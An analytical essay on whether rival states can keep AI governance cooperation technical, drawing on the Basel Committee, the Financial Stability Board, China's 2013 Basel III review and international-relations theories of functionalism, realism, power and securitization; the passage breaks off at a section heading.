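# Can rival states keep AI cooperation technical? Lessons from financial regulation

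## The question and the ideas behind it

Governments cooperate on bank regulation largely through committees of specialist officials. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international standards for bank capital (owners' money that can absorb losses) and liquidity (cash, or assets a bank can quickly turn into cash). The Financial Stability Board (FSB), made up of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, mostly from the G20 group of large economies, watches for risks to the world financial system. China joined both in 2009, and other members of the Basel Committee have since graded China's rules compliant with the committee's standards.

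AI has younger institutions. In 2023, Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Other governments followed, and several institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The institutes have an international network that does not include China.

The obvious explanation is that governments treat AI as a matter of national security and leave bank capital to bank supervisors. That may be right, but it is unclear how much this difference explains, because finance has a security side too. The United States uses the dollar to punish adversaries, yet American and Chinese bank supervisors still sit on the same committee. Does treating AI as a security matter rule out the quiet cooperation among experts that finance achieved, or does something else about AI get in the way?

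### How the Basel Committee and the FSB work

The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* page lists 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. The United States has four, including the Federal Reserve Board. China has two: the People's Bank of China, its central bank, and the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises its banks. Finance ministries are not members. Under the Committee's *Charter*, representatives should be senior enough to commit their institutions, typically a head of banking supervision or a deputy governor. They generally meet three times a year. Groups of staff experts do much of the work between meetings, and a panel of central-bank governors and heads of supervision endorses the major decisions.

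The committee decides by consensus, so its members cannot outvote one another, and a determined objector can hold up a standard. On paper this gives the People's Bank of China as much say as the Federal Reserve. (Consensus does not settle who writes the first draft.)

The result is soft law, meaning international standards that states agree to follow but that do not bind them legally. Under its charter, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. Members promise to write the standards into their own rules by an agreed date, following their own legal procedures, and to have the resulting rules reviewed. The standards are minimums, so a country may be stricter. The book chapter *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* points out that governments still follow the standards widely, including governments with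 no seat on the committee.

In *The Real New World Order*, the American international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter (1997) argued that regulators will largely comply with non-binding agreements because these help them enforce their own national laws. Regulators already police banks and securities fraud at home, but money crosses borders more easily than they can, so each can enforce national law better if foreign counterparts adopt similar rules.

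Slaughter argued more broadly that the state was separating into its functional parts (courts, regulatory agencies, even legislatures), each dealing directly with its counterparts abroad. Regulators from different countries who deal with each other regularly and directly, without a treaty organization, form a transgovernmental network. One of her main examples was the Basel Committee, which central-bank governors had created by agreement among themselves. In 1988 it adopted capital requirements for the banks its members supervised, without a treaty or any involvement by the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund.

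She also expected such networks to work whether or not the governments involved were liberal democracies. Her best example could not show this, because the committee she described had twelve members, all from the United States, its allies, and neutral Sweden and Switzerland. The first test of whether such a network could work between rivals began when China joined in 2009.

The FSB is closer to political leaders. The G20's heads of government gave it its mandate at their London summit in April 2009, and it reports to them. The Financial Stability Board (2012) charter opens membership to finance ministries as well as central banks and regulators, and allots seats partly by the size of a country's economy and financial markets. The Plenary, the FSB's only decision-making body, now has 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions, plus a few from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, according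 to the Financial Stability Board's *Organisational Structure and Governance* page. China's three representatives are a vice minister of finance, the governor of the People's Bank and the head of the banking regulator, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Members of the FSB*. The Plenary, too, decides by consensus. By its own terms, the charter is not meant to create any legal rights or obligations.

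Presidents and prime ministers mostly leave these bodies alone. One reason is that in many countries the law shields central bankers from day-to-day instruction by politicians. Another is that few politicians are interested in technical questions such as how to measure the risk of a portfolio of mortgages. The meetings are also closed, so delegates can make concessions without press coverage. The process is only partly secret, however, because the Basel Committee has to publish draft standards for comment, normally for 90 days.

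Independence explains less about China than about most other members. By law, the People's Bank works under the leadership of the State Council, China's cabinet. If Chinese leaders keep out of the committee's business, they do so by choice and could step in without changing any statute. The Chinese case is more interesting for AI because hardly any of the officials involved in AI have a central banker's legal protection.

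### Depoliticization

Political scientists use "depoliticization" to mean moving a decision from elected politicians to experts, rules or agencies so that it is handled as a technical matter. Technocratic cooperation is cooperation between states on those terms, carried out by specialist officials with little day-to-day direction from political leaders.

The literature on depoliticization began with domestic economic policy. Wamsley (2024), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, traces the practice back to economic theories of the 1970s, which held that democratic pressures distort economic policy and that independent experts should make it. The political economist Peter Burnham, whose definition most later writers start from, described depoliticization as placing the political character of decision-making at one remove. Under this definition, the decision is still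 political, but politicians are further removed from it, which helps them when the decision is painful.

Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, identified three tactics politicians use to depoliticise a decision. They can hand it to an independent body, adopt a fixed rule and say they have to follow it, or persuade the public that outside forces, such as global markets, leave no choice. Bank regulation combines the first two, with an independent agency enforcing a numerical minimum that a committee abroad has agreed. Flinders and Buller doubted that "depoliticization" was the right word, since the politics continues in a different arena.

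Critics of the Basel Committee build on that doubt. Slaughter (2004) collected their complaints in *A New World Order*, and the one she heard most often was that these networks are made up of technocrats. Critics argue that central bankers and regulators who meet regularly come to see deeply political trade-offs as neutral questions of expertise, and that meeting abroad and in private lets them escape the interest groups and elected representatives who would challenge that view. The usual example is the capital ratio. Some economists blamed the 1988 requirements for contributing to a global recession. The legal scholar Jonathan Macey went further and argued that regulators wanted the accord for their own benefit, and that Japanese officials in particular used a foreign commitment to win more discretion at home.

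Slaughter replied that many countries deliberately insulate central bankers from politics, and asked why they should be more constrained when they coordinate with foreigners than when they act alone. She also thought the evidence did not point to a secret cabal, because later attempts to agree on similar rules had failed. But she conceded that the worry would grow if networks gained real power to make rules.

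Her reply is a decent answer to the charge that the officials lack a mandate, but it does not address the other half of the objection, that a capital rule creates winners and losers whoever writes it. This second half matters more for cooperation between rivals. If leaving the rule to experts hides a conflict of interest without settling it, a minister who notices that his own country's banks are losing out can reopen the question at any time. On this view, technical cooperation lasts as long as nobody powerful looks closely, or those who do decide that the bargain is still worth keeping.

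### Securitization

Securitization pulls an issue the other way, toward leaders and emergency powers, by presenting it as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. (The word's financial meaning, bundling loans into securities that investors can buy, is unrelated.) The theory comes from *Security* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998), which starts from the idea that calling something a security issue is itself an act, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

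Someone, usually in a position of authority, claims that a danger threatens the existence of something valued, such as the state, the economy or a way of life. The theory calls the threatened thing the referent object. Taureck (2006), in *Securitization theory and securitization studies*, quotes the book's version of the claim: "If we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant". The claimant then asks for measures that the ordinary rules would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency powers or bypassing the legislature. The claim and the request are only a "securitizing move", which succeeds when the relevant audience, such as a parliament, the voters or a circle of senior officials, accepts that breaking the rules is legitimate.

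Securitization does not depend on whether the danger is real, so a real threat can go unsecuritized for years while an invented one is used to justify a crackdown. Wæver regarded securitization as generally a failure of normal politics and preferred returning issues to ordinary public debate. Taureck carefully separates that preference from the theory, which only describes the effects of security claims.

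The hard part in practice is deciding what counts as exceptional. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) reviews a long dispute over where normal politics stops. AI policy is difficult to classify because an agency can write a licensing rule under an old statute, take public comments on it, and justify every line by the danger from a foreign adversary. The procedure suggests that the agency is still within normal politics, even though its reasoning suggests otherwise.

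*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) separates security talk about threats from security talk about risks. Threat talk names an adversary, stresses urgency and justifies extraordinary action. Risk talk describes conditions that might lead to harm, often without identifying an enemy, and justifies precautions such as safety margins and monitoring. The study coded 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. "Security" was the most frequent label, with 1,367 occurrences, and "risk" was close behind with 1,135, while "threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mainly used risk talk, and a 2024 State Department statement did not frame AI as a security problem. The technical organizations mostly described a danger to humanity as a whole, which is another kind of security claim.

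"AI is a national security issue" covers several positions, and some of them sound much like bank supervision. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the language of risk makes lasting cooperation easier. That is plausible, but their evidence cannot establish it, because they counted words in a small, hand-picked set of American texts and did not measure whether the language affected how much any government cooperated. The evidence does show that even one government framed AI as a security issue in more than one way.

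### From technical to political to securitized

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place public issues on a scale, which the website E-International Relations describes in its introduction to their theory. An issue is non-politicized when the state does not deal with it, politicized when it is part of ordinary public policy, and securitized when someone has successfully presented it as a threat to survival. States everywhere regulate bank capital, so it is not non-politicized. For issues like this, the lowest position is technical, meaning that the state acts but leaves the matter to specialists.

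A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its assets, after weighting each asset for risk. The 1988 accord set the minimum at 8 percent. A bank with $100 billion in ordinary company loans, which carried full weight, needed $8 billion of capital. If it held the same amount in home mortgages, which carried half weight, it needed $4 billion. The technical version of the issue is what the mortgage weight should be, which specialists can argue about for months using data on how often borrowers default.

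It becomes political when someone points out that the lower weight makes mortgages cheaper to fund than loans to small firms. Builders, banks and housing ministers then take positions, and legislators hold hearings. Securitizing it goes a step further. Suppose a government declared that a rival's state-backed banks were using thin capital to buy up its critical industries, and that national survival was at stake. If the legislature agreed, the government might bar those banks, stop sharing supervisory data and leave the committee, even though the ratio was still calculated in the same way.

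An AI model's ability to find flaws in software can be treated as a technical, political or security issue. At the technical end, testers give the model a set of programs, count the flaws it finds, and check whether it can turn any of them into a working attack. They argue about whether the programs resemble real ones and how many attempts the model should get. The political questions are about what should follow from a high score: whether the developer must delay release, who gets early access to repair their systems, and who pays for the repairs. An official who wants to securitize the issue can say that a rival with this model could shut down the power grid, so the government must classify the results and forbid its testers to discuss them with foreigners.

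That official would find it easier to persuade an audience than the one who was alarmed about capital ratios. An attacker could use a list of unrepaired software flaws immediately, but couldn't use a formula for weighting mortgages to attack a bank. The security claim therefore rests partly on the material itself, not only on how officials describe it. Much of the testers' other knowledge, such as how to score an attempt or how many runs make a result reliable, looks much more like the mortgage formula.

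## Four explanations of when rivalry stops technical cooperation

Scholars of international relations have four main explanations for why some rivalries end contact between experts and others don't. Functionalists expect cooperation on narrow tasks to survive rivalry. Realists expect it to fail when one side fears that the other is gaining more. Writers who stress power think experts get room to work only after the strongest states have agreed. The newest explanation looks at the security claims leaders make, especially whose survival they say is in danger.

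A single case can fit several of the four explanations, but they differ on what would have to change before American and Chinese AI specialists could work together.

### Functionalism: start with a narrow task

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist working in Britain, published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, while the Allies were discussing what should replace the League of Nations. He distrusted grand constitutional schemes because they asked states to give up too much sovereignty at once. He proposed a separate international agency for each practical task, such as running railways or controlling disease, with as much authority as the task required. He thought states could cooperate this way without trusting each other or settling their other quarrels first, as long as they shared a problem that none of them could solve alone. Mitrany hoped that people would come to depend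 on so many of these agencies that war would do them too much harm.

The American political scientist Ernst Haas turned this into a theory of how cooperation spreads. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which put six countries' coal and steel under a common authority. Haas doubted that specialists could keep politics out. He thought cooperation grew through "spillover", in which firms, unions and officials found they could get things they wanted from the new body and then pressed it to take on neighbouring tasks. In 1968 he wrote that West European states had stopped arguing over slices of the pie and were arguing about how to make it bigger. Grieco (1988) quoted that line in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* while attacking the whole school.

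The West Europeans were allies under American protection, so the International Labour Organization, which sets labour standards and had both superpowers as members, is a harder test. Haas used it as his main case in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964). The United States left in 1977, complaining that other members had politicized the organization, and returned in 1980. So a narrow mandate did not keep Cold War politics out of the organization, although it survived the dispute and the United States evidently still wanted to be a member.

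If functionalists are right, bank supervisors and central bankers should keep meeting through trade disputes and sanctions, and perhaps even through a war between members, because they still share the problem that brought them together. Functionalists would advise states to begin AI cooperation with something dull, such as a common format for reporting test results, and let it grow from there.

Functionalism, though, makes both a weak claim, that technical contact survives rivalry, and a strong one, that it softens rivalry. A committee that kept meeting for decades while its members' relations steadily worsened would support the weak claim and count against the strong one.

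### Realism: who gains more?

Realists start from anarchy, by which they mean that no government stands above states. Grieco, a political scientist, argued that anarchy discourages states from cooperating even when they share interests, and that international institutions can do little to change this.

Grieco's opponents, the neoliberal institutionalists, included Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane. They agreed that nobody enforces promises between states, but thought this mainly created a problem of cheating, which states can manage. States that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a cheat later, and institutions make cheating easier to spot. Grieco replied that states also worry about relative gains, meaning what they gain from cooperation compared with what their rivals gain. Inspection can't remove this worry, because a partner may keep every promise, gain more, and later turn the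 difference into military strength or bargaining power.

He put the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain from an agreement and W is its partner's. The coefficient k measures how much the state minds the gap between the two gains, and U is the value it puts on the agreement after accounting for that gap. The institutionalists in effect set k at zero, so U equals V and any gain is worth having. Grieco thought k was always above zero, lower between allies and higher between adversaries.

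Suppose an agreement would give one state a gain of 3 and its rival 5. The gap is 2, so U = 3 − 2k. If k is 1, the deal is worth 1 and the state signs. If k is 1.5, the deal is worth nothing. If k is 2, the deal is worth minus 1 and the state refuses, even though signing would leave it 3 units better off in absolute terms.

More generally, a state that stands to gain less than its partner refuses once k exceeds V/(W − V). Negotiators can't do much about k, but they can narrow the gap between the two gains. If the rival hands over one unit, each side gains 4 and k no longer matters. So under the realist argument, adversaries can cooperate, but they will haggle over who gets what even when everybody gains, and a lopsided bargain will fail.

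The formula's weakness is that nobody can observe k, so whenever talks collapse, a realist can say that k must have been high. The theory needs an independent account of when states should care about the gap, and two papers from 1991 tried to supply one.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains hinder cooperation between two states, but argued that the effect weakens as more competitors enter. To see why, the example above can be extended to a third state that worries the first just as much, stays out of the agreement and gains nothing. If the first state compares itself with the average of its two rivals, it compares its own 3 with 2.5. Now U = 3 + 0.5k, and it signs however large k is, because refusing would mean forgoing its gain over the outsider. (Averaging is only the simplest way to extend the formula, and a state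 that feared one rival far more than the other would weight them differently.) Snidal conceded to the realists that relative gains may still shape cooperation where a few states matter much more than the rest. The Basel Committee has members from 28 jurisdictions, but competition at the frontier of AI is mostly between two countries, the number at which relative gains hinder cooperation most.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, questioned whether the concern with relative gains is a fixed preference and traced it instead to the constraints states face. In his model, states want only to do well for themselves, but they may still worry about a partner's gains because the partner could use them in a war. Cooperation breaks down if fighting would do a state so little harm that it is tempted to attack. When war would be too damaging to be a real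 option, the same states accept deals they would otherwise have refused.

Powell's reply is more useful for AI because it lets k vary with the situation and the subject. The same two governments could have a low k for mortgage weights and a high k for computer code that can disable a power grid. Nuclear powers have strong reasons not to fight each other over either. But cyberattacks and financial sanctions do much less harm than war to the state that uses them, and by the same logic a gain that makes them more effective should raise k. Much then depends on separability, the extent to which states can share safety knowledge without also giving a rival useful capability or secrets.

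This revised version of realism predicts that technical contact will break down wherever the material itself can be used for coercion, whatever officials call it. Rivalry would therefore disrupt cooperation on control over payments but not on capital standards. In AI, states would share methods for running tests more widely than dangerous findings from those tests.

### Power: did the strongest states agree first?

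A third group of scholars thinks the explanation should start with governments, not expert committees. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the American political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that the governments with the largest markets, by which he meant the United States and the European Union, decide whether international regulation works. When they agree, they pick whichever forum suits them, and effective rules follow. Otherwise, each may gather followers around its own standard, or they may all sign an agreement that nobody intends to enforce.

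Beth Simmons made a related argument about finance in 2001. In her account, regulators in a dominant financial centre, chiefly the United States, write a rule for their own reasons. Foreign regulators may want to copy it, for example because investors distrust banks with thin capital, and then the centre needs to apply little pressure. In other areas, foreign regulators do better by staying lax. A country can profit from bank secrecy, and if that helps launderers move money through New York, the United States has a reason to apply pressure.

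On this account, leaders leave a committee alone because its members are already doing what the leaders want, so the committee's insulation results from agreement rather than causing it. The 1988 capital accord fits this pattern because the United States and Britain had already reached their own accord in 1987. For AI, this implies that giving officials closed meetings and a consensus rule would achieve little as long as Washington and Beijing wanted different things.

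But governments often have no settled view of a technical question until specialists give them one. Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that this happened with missile defence. In the late 1950s and 1960s, American strategists worked out why defences against nuclear missiles might make war more likely. The idea spread to Soviet scientists and officials, and in 1972 the two governments limited such defences by treaty. If Adler is right, experts helped create the agreement between the two strongest states of the time.

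This explanation can also become circular. If we infer from successful cooperation that the great powers agreed, we can't then use their agreement to explain the success. A fair test has to establish what each government wanted before the experts met.

Like functionalism, the power explanation predicts that American and Chinese bank supervisors will keep meeting during disputes about tariffs or Taiwan. But if the dispute were about bank capital itself, a functionalist would expect the committee to help settle it, while Drezner would expect the committee to stall until the governments had settled it. The power explanation also predicts that expert contact will start or stop soon after political decisions are made.

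### Framing: whose survival is at stake?

The political scientist Nathan A. Sears wrote a dissertation on why states fail to act against dangers that could destroy civilization. He began with securitization theory and noticed that a single danger can support two rival security claims. The national claim is that an enemy will get the weapon first. The humanity-level claim, which scholars call macrosecuritization, is that the weapon itself threatens all people.

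No world government exists to make the humanity-level claim and act on it, so the great powers decide what happens. If they accept that claim, they may agree on mutual restraint. If they put the national claim first, each relies on its own strength because it fears its rival more than the common danger.

Sears studied three cases in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI since 2014. In each he looked at how stable the balance of power was, how strong the domestic groups pushing each claim were, and what political leaders believed. He also surveyed a wider set of cases. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a colleague, lists nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter among the dangers on which Sears thought the great powers had reached agreement. It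 lists climate change, biodiversity loss, AI and the abolition of nuclear weapons among the failures.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control the dangerous parts of nuclear work. The Soviet Union would not give up its bomb project while the Americans kept their bombs. Leading scientists had made the humanity-level case, but *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears, concludes that President Truman only half believed it and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. The atomic case therefore fits Sears's theory, but it fits Grieco's equally well, because the Soviet Union faced an enormous gap and had good reason to mind it.

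The Biological Weapons Convention is the best evidence that a humanity-level claim can win, but it is weak evidence. Belfield points out that the Soviet Union signed the treaty, cheated, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials doubted their military value. States may simply have banned weapons that at least one of them did not much want.

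Sears's explanation is also close to circular. It uses the failure of humanity-level claims to explain poor outcomes, but it counts a claim as a failure if it does not produce a response large enough to deal with the danger.

In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the US government should take charge of AI development, protect the models from Chinese spies, and win the race to superintelligence. He expected AI systems to start improving AI research within a few years, leading quickly to superintelligence and a decisive military advantage for whoever had it. He acknowledged the danger that such systems would escape control, but argued that a country needs a lead in order to be careful. The United States could spend an extra six months on safety at the most dangerous point if it led by one or two years, but not if it led by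 only one or two months.

Gideon Futerman, a researcher on existential risk, replied the same year by applying Sears's theory to the essay. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". He mainly argued that the national framing crowds out the humanity-level one, making governments less likely to deal with the danger. He thought the essay could help bring about the race it described. He added that a government that saw AI as a matter of national survival might find it very hard to slow down even with a lead, because security officials easily believe they are in a race when they are not. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and in the late 1950s American officials believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist.

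Futerman also argued that the essay's military premise could give rivals a reason to cooperate. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a state that expected its rival to build it would have a reason to attack first. Both sides might then prefer that nobody build it, and they could bargain more easily than in 1946 because neither would have to give up a weapon it already had.

This is a strong criticism of Aschenbrenner's plan, but it doesn't show that the alternative is available. Futerman conceded that he had not fully defended its feasibility. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that no attempt to securitize nuclear weapons or climate change at the level of humanity has succeeded so far. They blame the state system. States assume that they will exist indefinitely, so a claim that humanity's time may run out challenges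 that system, and officials reinterpret the danger as something they can live with.

The history of 1946 is slight evidence to the contrary, because the United States adopted a radical proposal as official policy. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* identifies a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world affairs as conditions that make this more likely. It adds that people had by then seen what atomic bombs did to cities, and that future technologies may not give such a warning before governments have to act.

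Talk of danger to humanity also doesn't reliably lead to the measures its supporters want. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people discuss military AI and nuclear weapons, finds that visions of catastrophe increasingly steer governments toward managing risk and limiting who gets the technology, and away from bans or disarmament. Governments can limit who gets AI and still exclude China. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, go further and argue that AI companies and safety organizations use existential risk and the race with China together to justify looser safety thresholds than other dangerous technologies must meet. They contrast this with American nuclear engineering during the Cold War, when the risk analyst Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people for nuclear power, despite the arms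 race with the Soviet Union. They also argue that unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure would weaken the United States against China, an objection on Aschenbrenner's own terms.

Both sides of the Futerman-Aschenbrenner dispute argue about emergency politics, in which states either race or agree to stop. Expert cooperation usually requires much less. Futerman noted that most work on AI safety, including technical standards and model evaluations, belongs to ordinary or depoliticized policy. Bank supervisors were likewise able to agree on a capital ratio without anyone declaring a threat to humanity. Technical contact may require only that the national claim not dominate.

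The framing explanation predicts that contact between experts will rise and fall with how leaders describe the threat, even when the technology and the balance of power stay the same. This prediction distinguishes it from realism, but leaders tend to change their language when the technology changes, so cases that can test the two explanations separately will be rare.

### Do the United States, Europe and China mean the same thing by "safety"?

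All four explanations assume that governments know what they would be cooperating on. Guo and Zhang (2026) dispute this in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, arguing that American, European and Chinese officials use the same words for different things, and that this would obstruct coordination even if the officials sincerely wanted it.

Their evidence comes from official policy texts of 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They name those three and do not list the rest. They moved a window of 15 words (or fixed phrases such as "high risk") through the texts and recorded which terms appeared together. For each pair of terms x and y, they then calculated

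NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] / −log₂P(x, y)

where P is the share of windows that contain a term, or both terms. The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the two terms appear together no more often than chance would produce. The scores let Guo and Zhang draw a network for each jurisdiction and look for the most connected terms.

The closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.517) and "robustness" in the American texts (0.383), where "reliability" came next. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and its closest neighbour was "stability" (0.242), followed by "evaluation" or "testing". Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure to keep in line with social and political order. They call this structural incommensurability, meaning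 that the three lack a common object to regulate and so cannot coordinate through technical adjustments alone.

The American finding rests on very little evidence. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows of the American texts. A 15-word window that moves forward one word at a time captures a single use of a word 15 times, so each word probably occurs once, and both may come from the same sentence. By the same calculation, "stability" occurs about nine times in the Chinese texts. The European link with "health" is much better supported, with 715 shared windows.

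The choice of texts also limits what the study can show about rivalry. The most connected terms in the American network include "privacy", "automated system" and "discrimination", which come from civil rights and consumer protection. Officials' concerns about China would appear in other documents, such as export rules and defence strategies. Two governments can also regulate chatbots differently and still compete for the same chips and military advantage. Guo and Zhang's argument that their findings undercut realist accounts therefore fails, because it assumes that states that govern different objects are not competing over a single asset.

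Their warning about vocabulary is still worth taking seriously. An American tester and a Chinese official could agree to exchange "safety evaluations" and then discover that one meant testing for attacks on software and the other for politically unacceptable answers. But bank supervisors also began with different national rules and definitions of capital, and they negotiated a common measure. AI may have lacked one in 2025 only because nobody had built it yet. If the obstacle is incommensurability, American and European AI officials should run into it too, even though they are not rivals.

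## China in the Basel Committee

Bank supervisors' common measure of capital began as a private agreement between American and British officials, not as a consensus reached through discussion. The two countries announced it in January 1987, and the rest of the Basel Committee had to decide whether it could risk refusing.

### How Washington and London set the 1988 standard

In the early 1980s several Latin American governments could not repay their foreign loans, and members of Congress began to doubt that large international banks had enough capital. They also feared that if only American banks had to hold more, foreign banks would take business from them. Saylor Academy's *Bank Regulatory Capital Requirements* traces the eventual accord to a 1983 law in which Congress pushed US regulators to raise capital requirements in several countries at once.

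That was hard to do in a committee that included Japan and France, whose banks had thinner capital. The Americans approached the British first. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) describes three months of talks and presents the result as a response to international banks, which wanted more similar national rules.

The OCC, FDIC and Federal Reserve (1987), the three federal agencies that supervise American banks, published the details on the same day. The two countries would use one definition of capital and weight a bank's assets at 0, 10, 25, 50 or 100 percent according to risk. They would also count promises that do not appear on a balance sheet, such as guarantees. The agencies had settled how to measure capital but had not yet chosen the minimum a bank needed.

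The stated aim of the Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) was convergence among all countries with major banking centres. *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response* (Walter, 2014) recounts the threat behind the proposal, that Britain and the United States might shut foreign banks out of their markets if the banks' home regulators did not adopt similar rules. The Japanese and Europeans won significant concessions in return. Japanese banks, for example, could count part of the unrealized gains on their shareholdings as capital. The Basel Committee adopted its standard in July 1988.

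The threat to close markets supports Drezner's account over Mitrany's. Still, Japan was an American ally, and nobody claimed that its banks endangered anyone's survival. The accord shows that two powerful countries can push a technical standard through a committee of friendly countries, but it provides little evidence about rivals.

### Why the club opened in 2009

At the start of 2009 the committee still had only 13 member countries, all rich. Their banks and supervisors had just produced the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. These countries' leaders needed help from large emerging economies and could no longer credibly claim that only their own supervisors were fit to write the rules.

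According to *An Unlikely Champion of Global Finance* (Knaack, 2017), leaders of the Group of Eight decided in 2008 to bring emerging economies into bodies such as the Basel Committee, and made the G20 the main forum for dealing with the financial crisis. The leading powers had also resisted giving the United Nations a serious role in global economic questions. Enlarging the existing committees gave the newcomers a voice and kept rule-making in institutions the rich countries had built.

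In March 2009 the committee admitted Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia (which was still a member when it invaded Ukraine in 2022). Its chairman, the Dutch central banker Nout Wellink, said the expansion would help the committee strengthen bank regulation worldwide. The trade-press report *Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia join Basel Committee* said China received its seat in recognition of its efforts to apply Basel II, the 2004 version of the committee's standards, to its internationally active banks. Within months the remaining G20 countries had joined, along with Hong Kong and Singapore.

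China's banks had only recently begun to meet the Committee's capital standards. An adviser to the country's bank regulator recalled in The Japan Times' *Chinese finance comes of age* (2011) that in 2002 none of its major banks met even the 1988 standard. According to official figures in Walter, banks that met the standard held 0.6 percent of the banking system's assets in 2003 and 99.9 percent by the end of 2008. The government had put new capital into the big state banks, taken bad loans off their books and sold some of their shares to investors.

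Basel III, the set of standards the committee agreed in 2010 in response to the crisis, was the first global financial standard that China helped to negotiate. Knaack finds that China neither shaped the rules nor resisted them, although analysts had expected it to do one or the other. China's banks did most of their business at home, and its supervisors had less experience than their Western colleagues. Because China was mostly accepting rules that others had drafted, its early years on the committee are a fairly easy test of cooperation between rivals.

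### How other members graded China's rules

Basel III raised the minimum for common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, from 2 to 7 percent of risk-weighted assets, including a buffer that banks may draw on in bad times. The standards are not legally binding, so in 2011 the committee set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) to check whether members had adopted them. Under the programme, members grade each other's rules.

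The Basel Committee assessed China's Basel III regulations in 2013. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2013) describes the procedure, which had three phases.

1. The China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC), the country's bank regulator at the time, compared its own rules with the Basel text.
2. Luigi Federico Signorini of the Bank of Italy led a team of six technical experts through the same comparison. They visited Beijing and questioned the CBRC, the People's Bank of China, several large banks and two accounting firms.
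3. Other reviewers gave the team technical feedback on its findings.

Chinese regulators issue decrees, notices and circulars of differing rank, and the team accepted only those that banks had to obey. They read the rules mostly in the CBRC's English translation and checked some passages against the Chinese.

The team then asked how much each departure from the Basel text changed banks' capital ratios, or might change them later. The CBRC supplied figures from 12 banks, which together held about 80 percent of domestic banking assets. Where the evidence was unclear, China had to show that a gap did not matter. The team gave no credit for rules stricter than Basel's, so China could not use them to make up for laxer ones.

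During the review, the CBRC corrected about 90 of the problems that had turned up. It issued four new regulatory documents on 19 July 2013, the team's cutoff date for considering new rules. The final grade therefore reflects the quality of China's original rules less than its willingness to change them while foreign officials were checking them. That willingness is the more interesting result for cooperation between rivals.

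The four possible grades are compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant and non-compliant. The Basel Committee's *China's implementation of Basel III* (2013) graded 12 of the 14 components of China's rules as compliant and two as largely compliant. Those two were the rules on what banks must disclose to the public and the standard method for weighting loans.

### A worked example, and what it gives away

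China gave loans between domestic banks a fixed risk weight, while the Basel rule tied the weight to the Chinese government's credit rating. Given the government's rating in 2013, China's rule was stricter than Basel's, but it would have been laxer after a downgrade.

Suppose a Chinese bank has $10 billion of capital and has lent $80 billion to companies, at a risk weight of 100 percent, and $40 billion to other Chinese banks. Suppose also that China's risk weight for loans to banks is fixed at 25 percent, while Basel's is 20 percent before a downgrade and 50 percent after it.

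| | China's rule | Basel, before a downgrade | Basel, after a downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans, weighted | $80bn | $80bn | $80bn |
| Loans to Chinese banks, weighted | $10bn | $8bn | $20bn |
| Risk-weighted assets | $90bn | $88bn | $100bn |
| Capital ratio | 11.1% | 11.4% | 10.0% |

Before a downgrade, China's rule would make the bank look slightly weaker than Basel's would. After a downgrade, the bank would still report 11.1 percent, when Basel's rule would give 10 percent. The CBRC said it was willing to revise the rule if China's rating changed significantly. The team thought a downgrade was possible and marked this component down, but left the overall grade at compliant.

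To do this calculation, the reviewers needed the text of the rule, which was public, and some totals for each kind of loan. They didn't need to know who the borrowers were. An American official who learned that a Chinese bank had lent $40 billion to other banks could do little with that information, and big listed banks already publish similar totals for their investors. Supervisors also hold more dangerous information, such as which bank is close to failing, which a hostile government could leak to start a run. But the reviewers did not assess whether any individual bank had enough capital.

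The procedure also partly eases the worry about relative gains. Reviewers ask specifically whether a deviation gives a country's banks an advantage over foreign competitors. A government that suspects a rival of cheating to make lending cheaper can therefore have the suspicion checked without the rival having to reveal many secrets.

### China scored higher than the United States and the European Union

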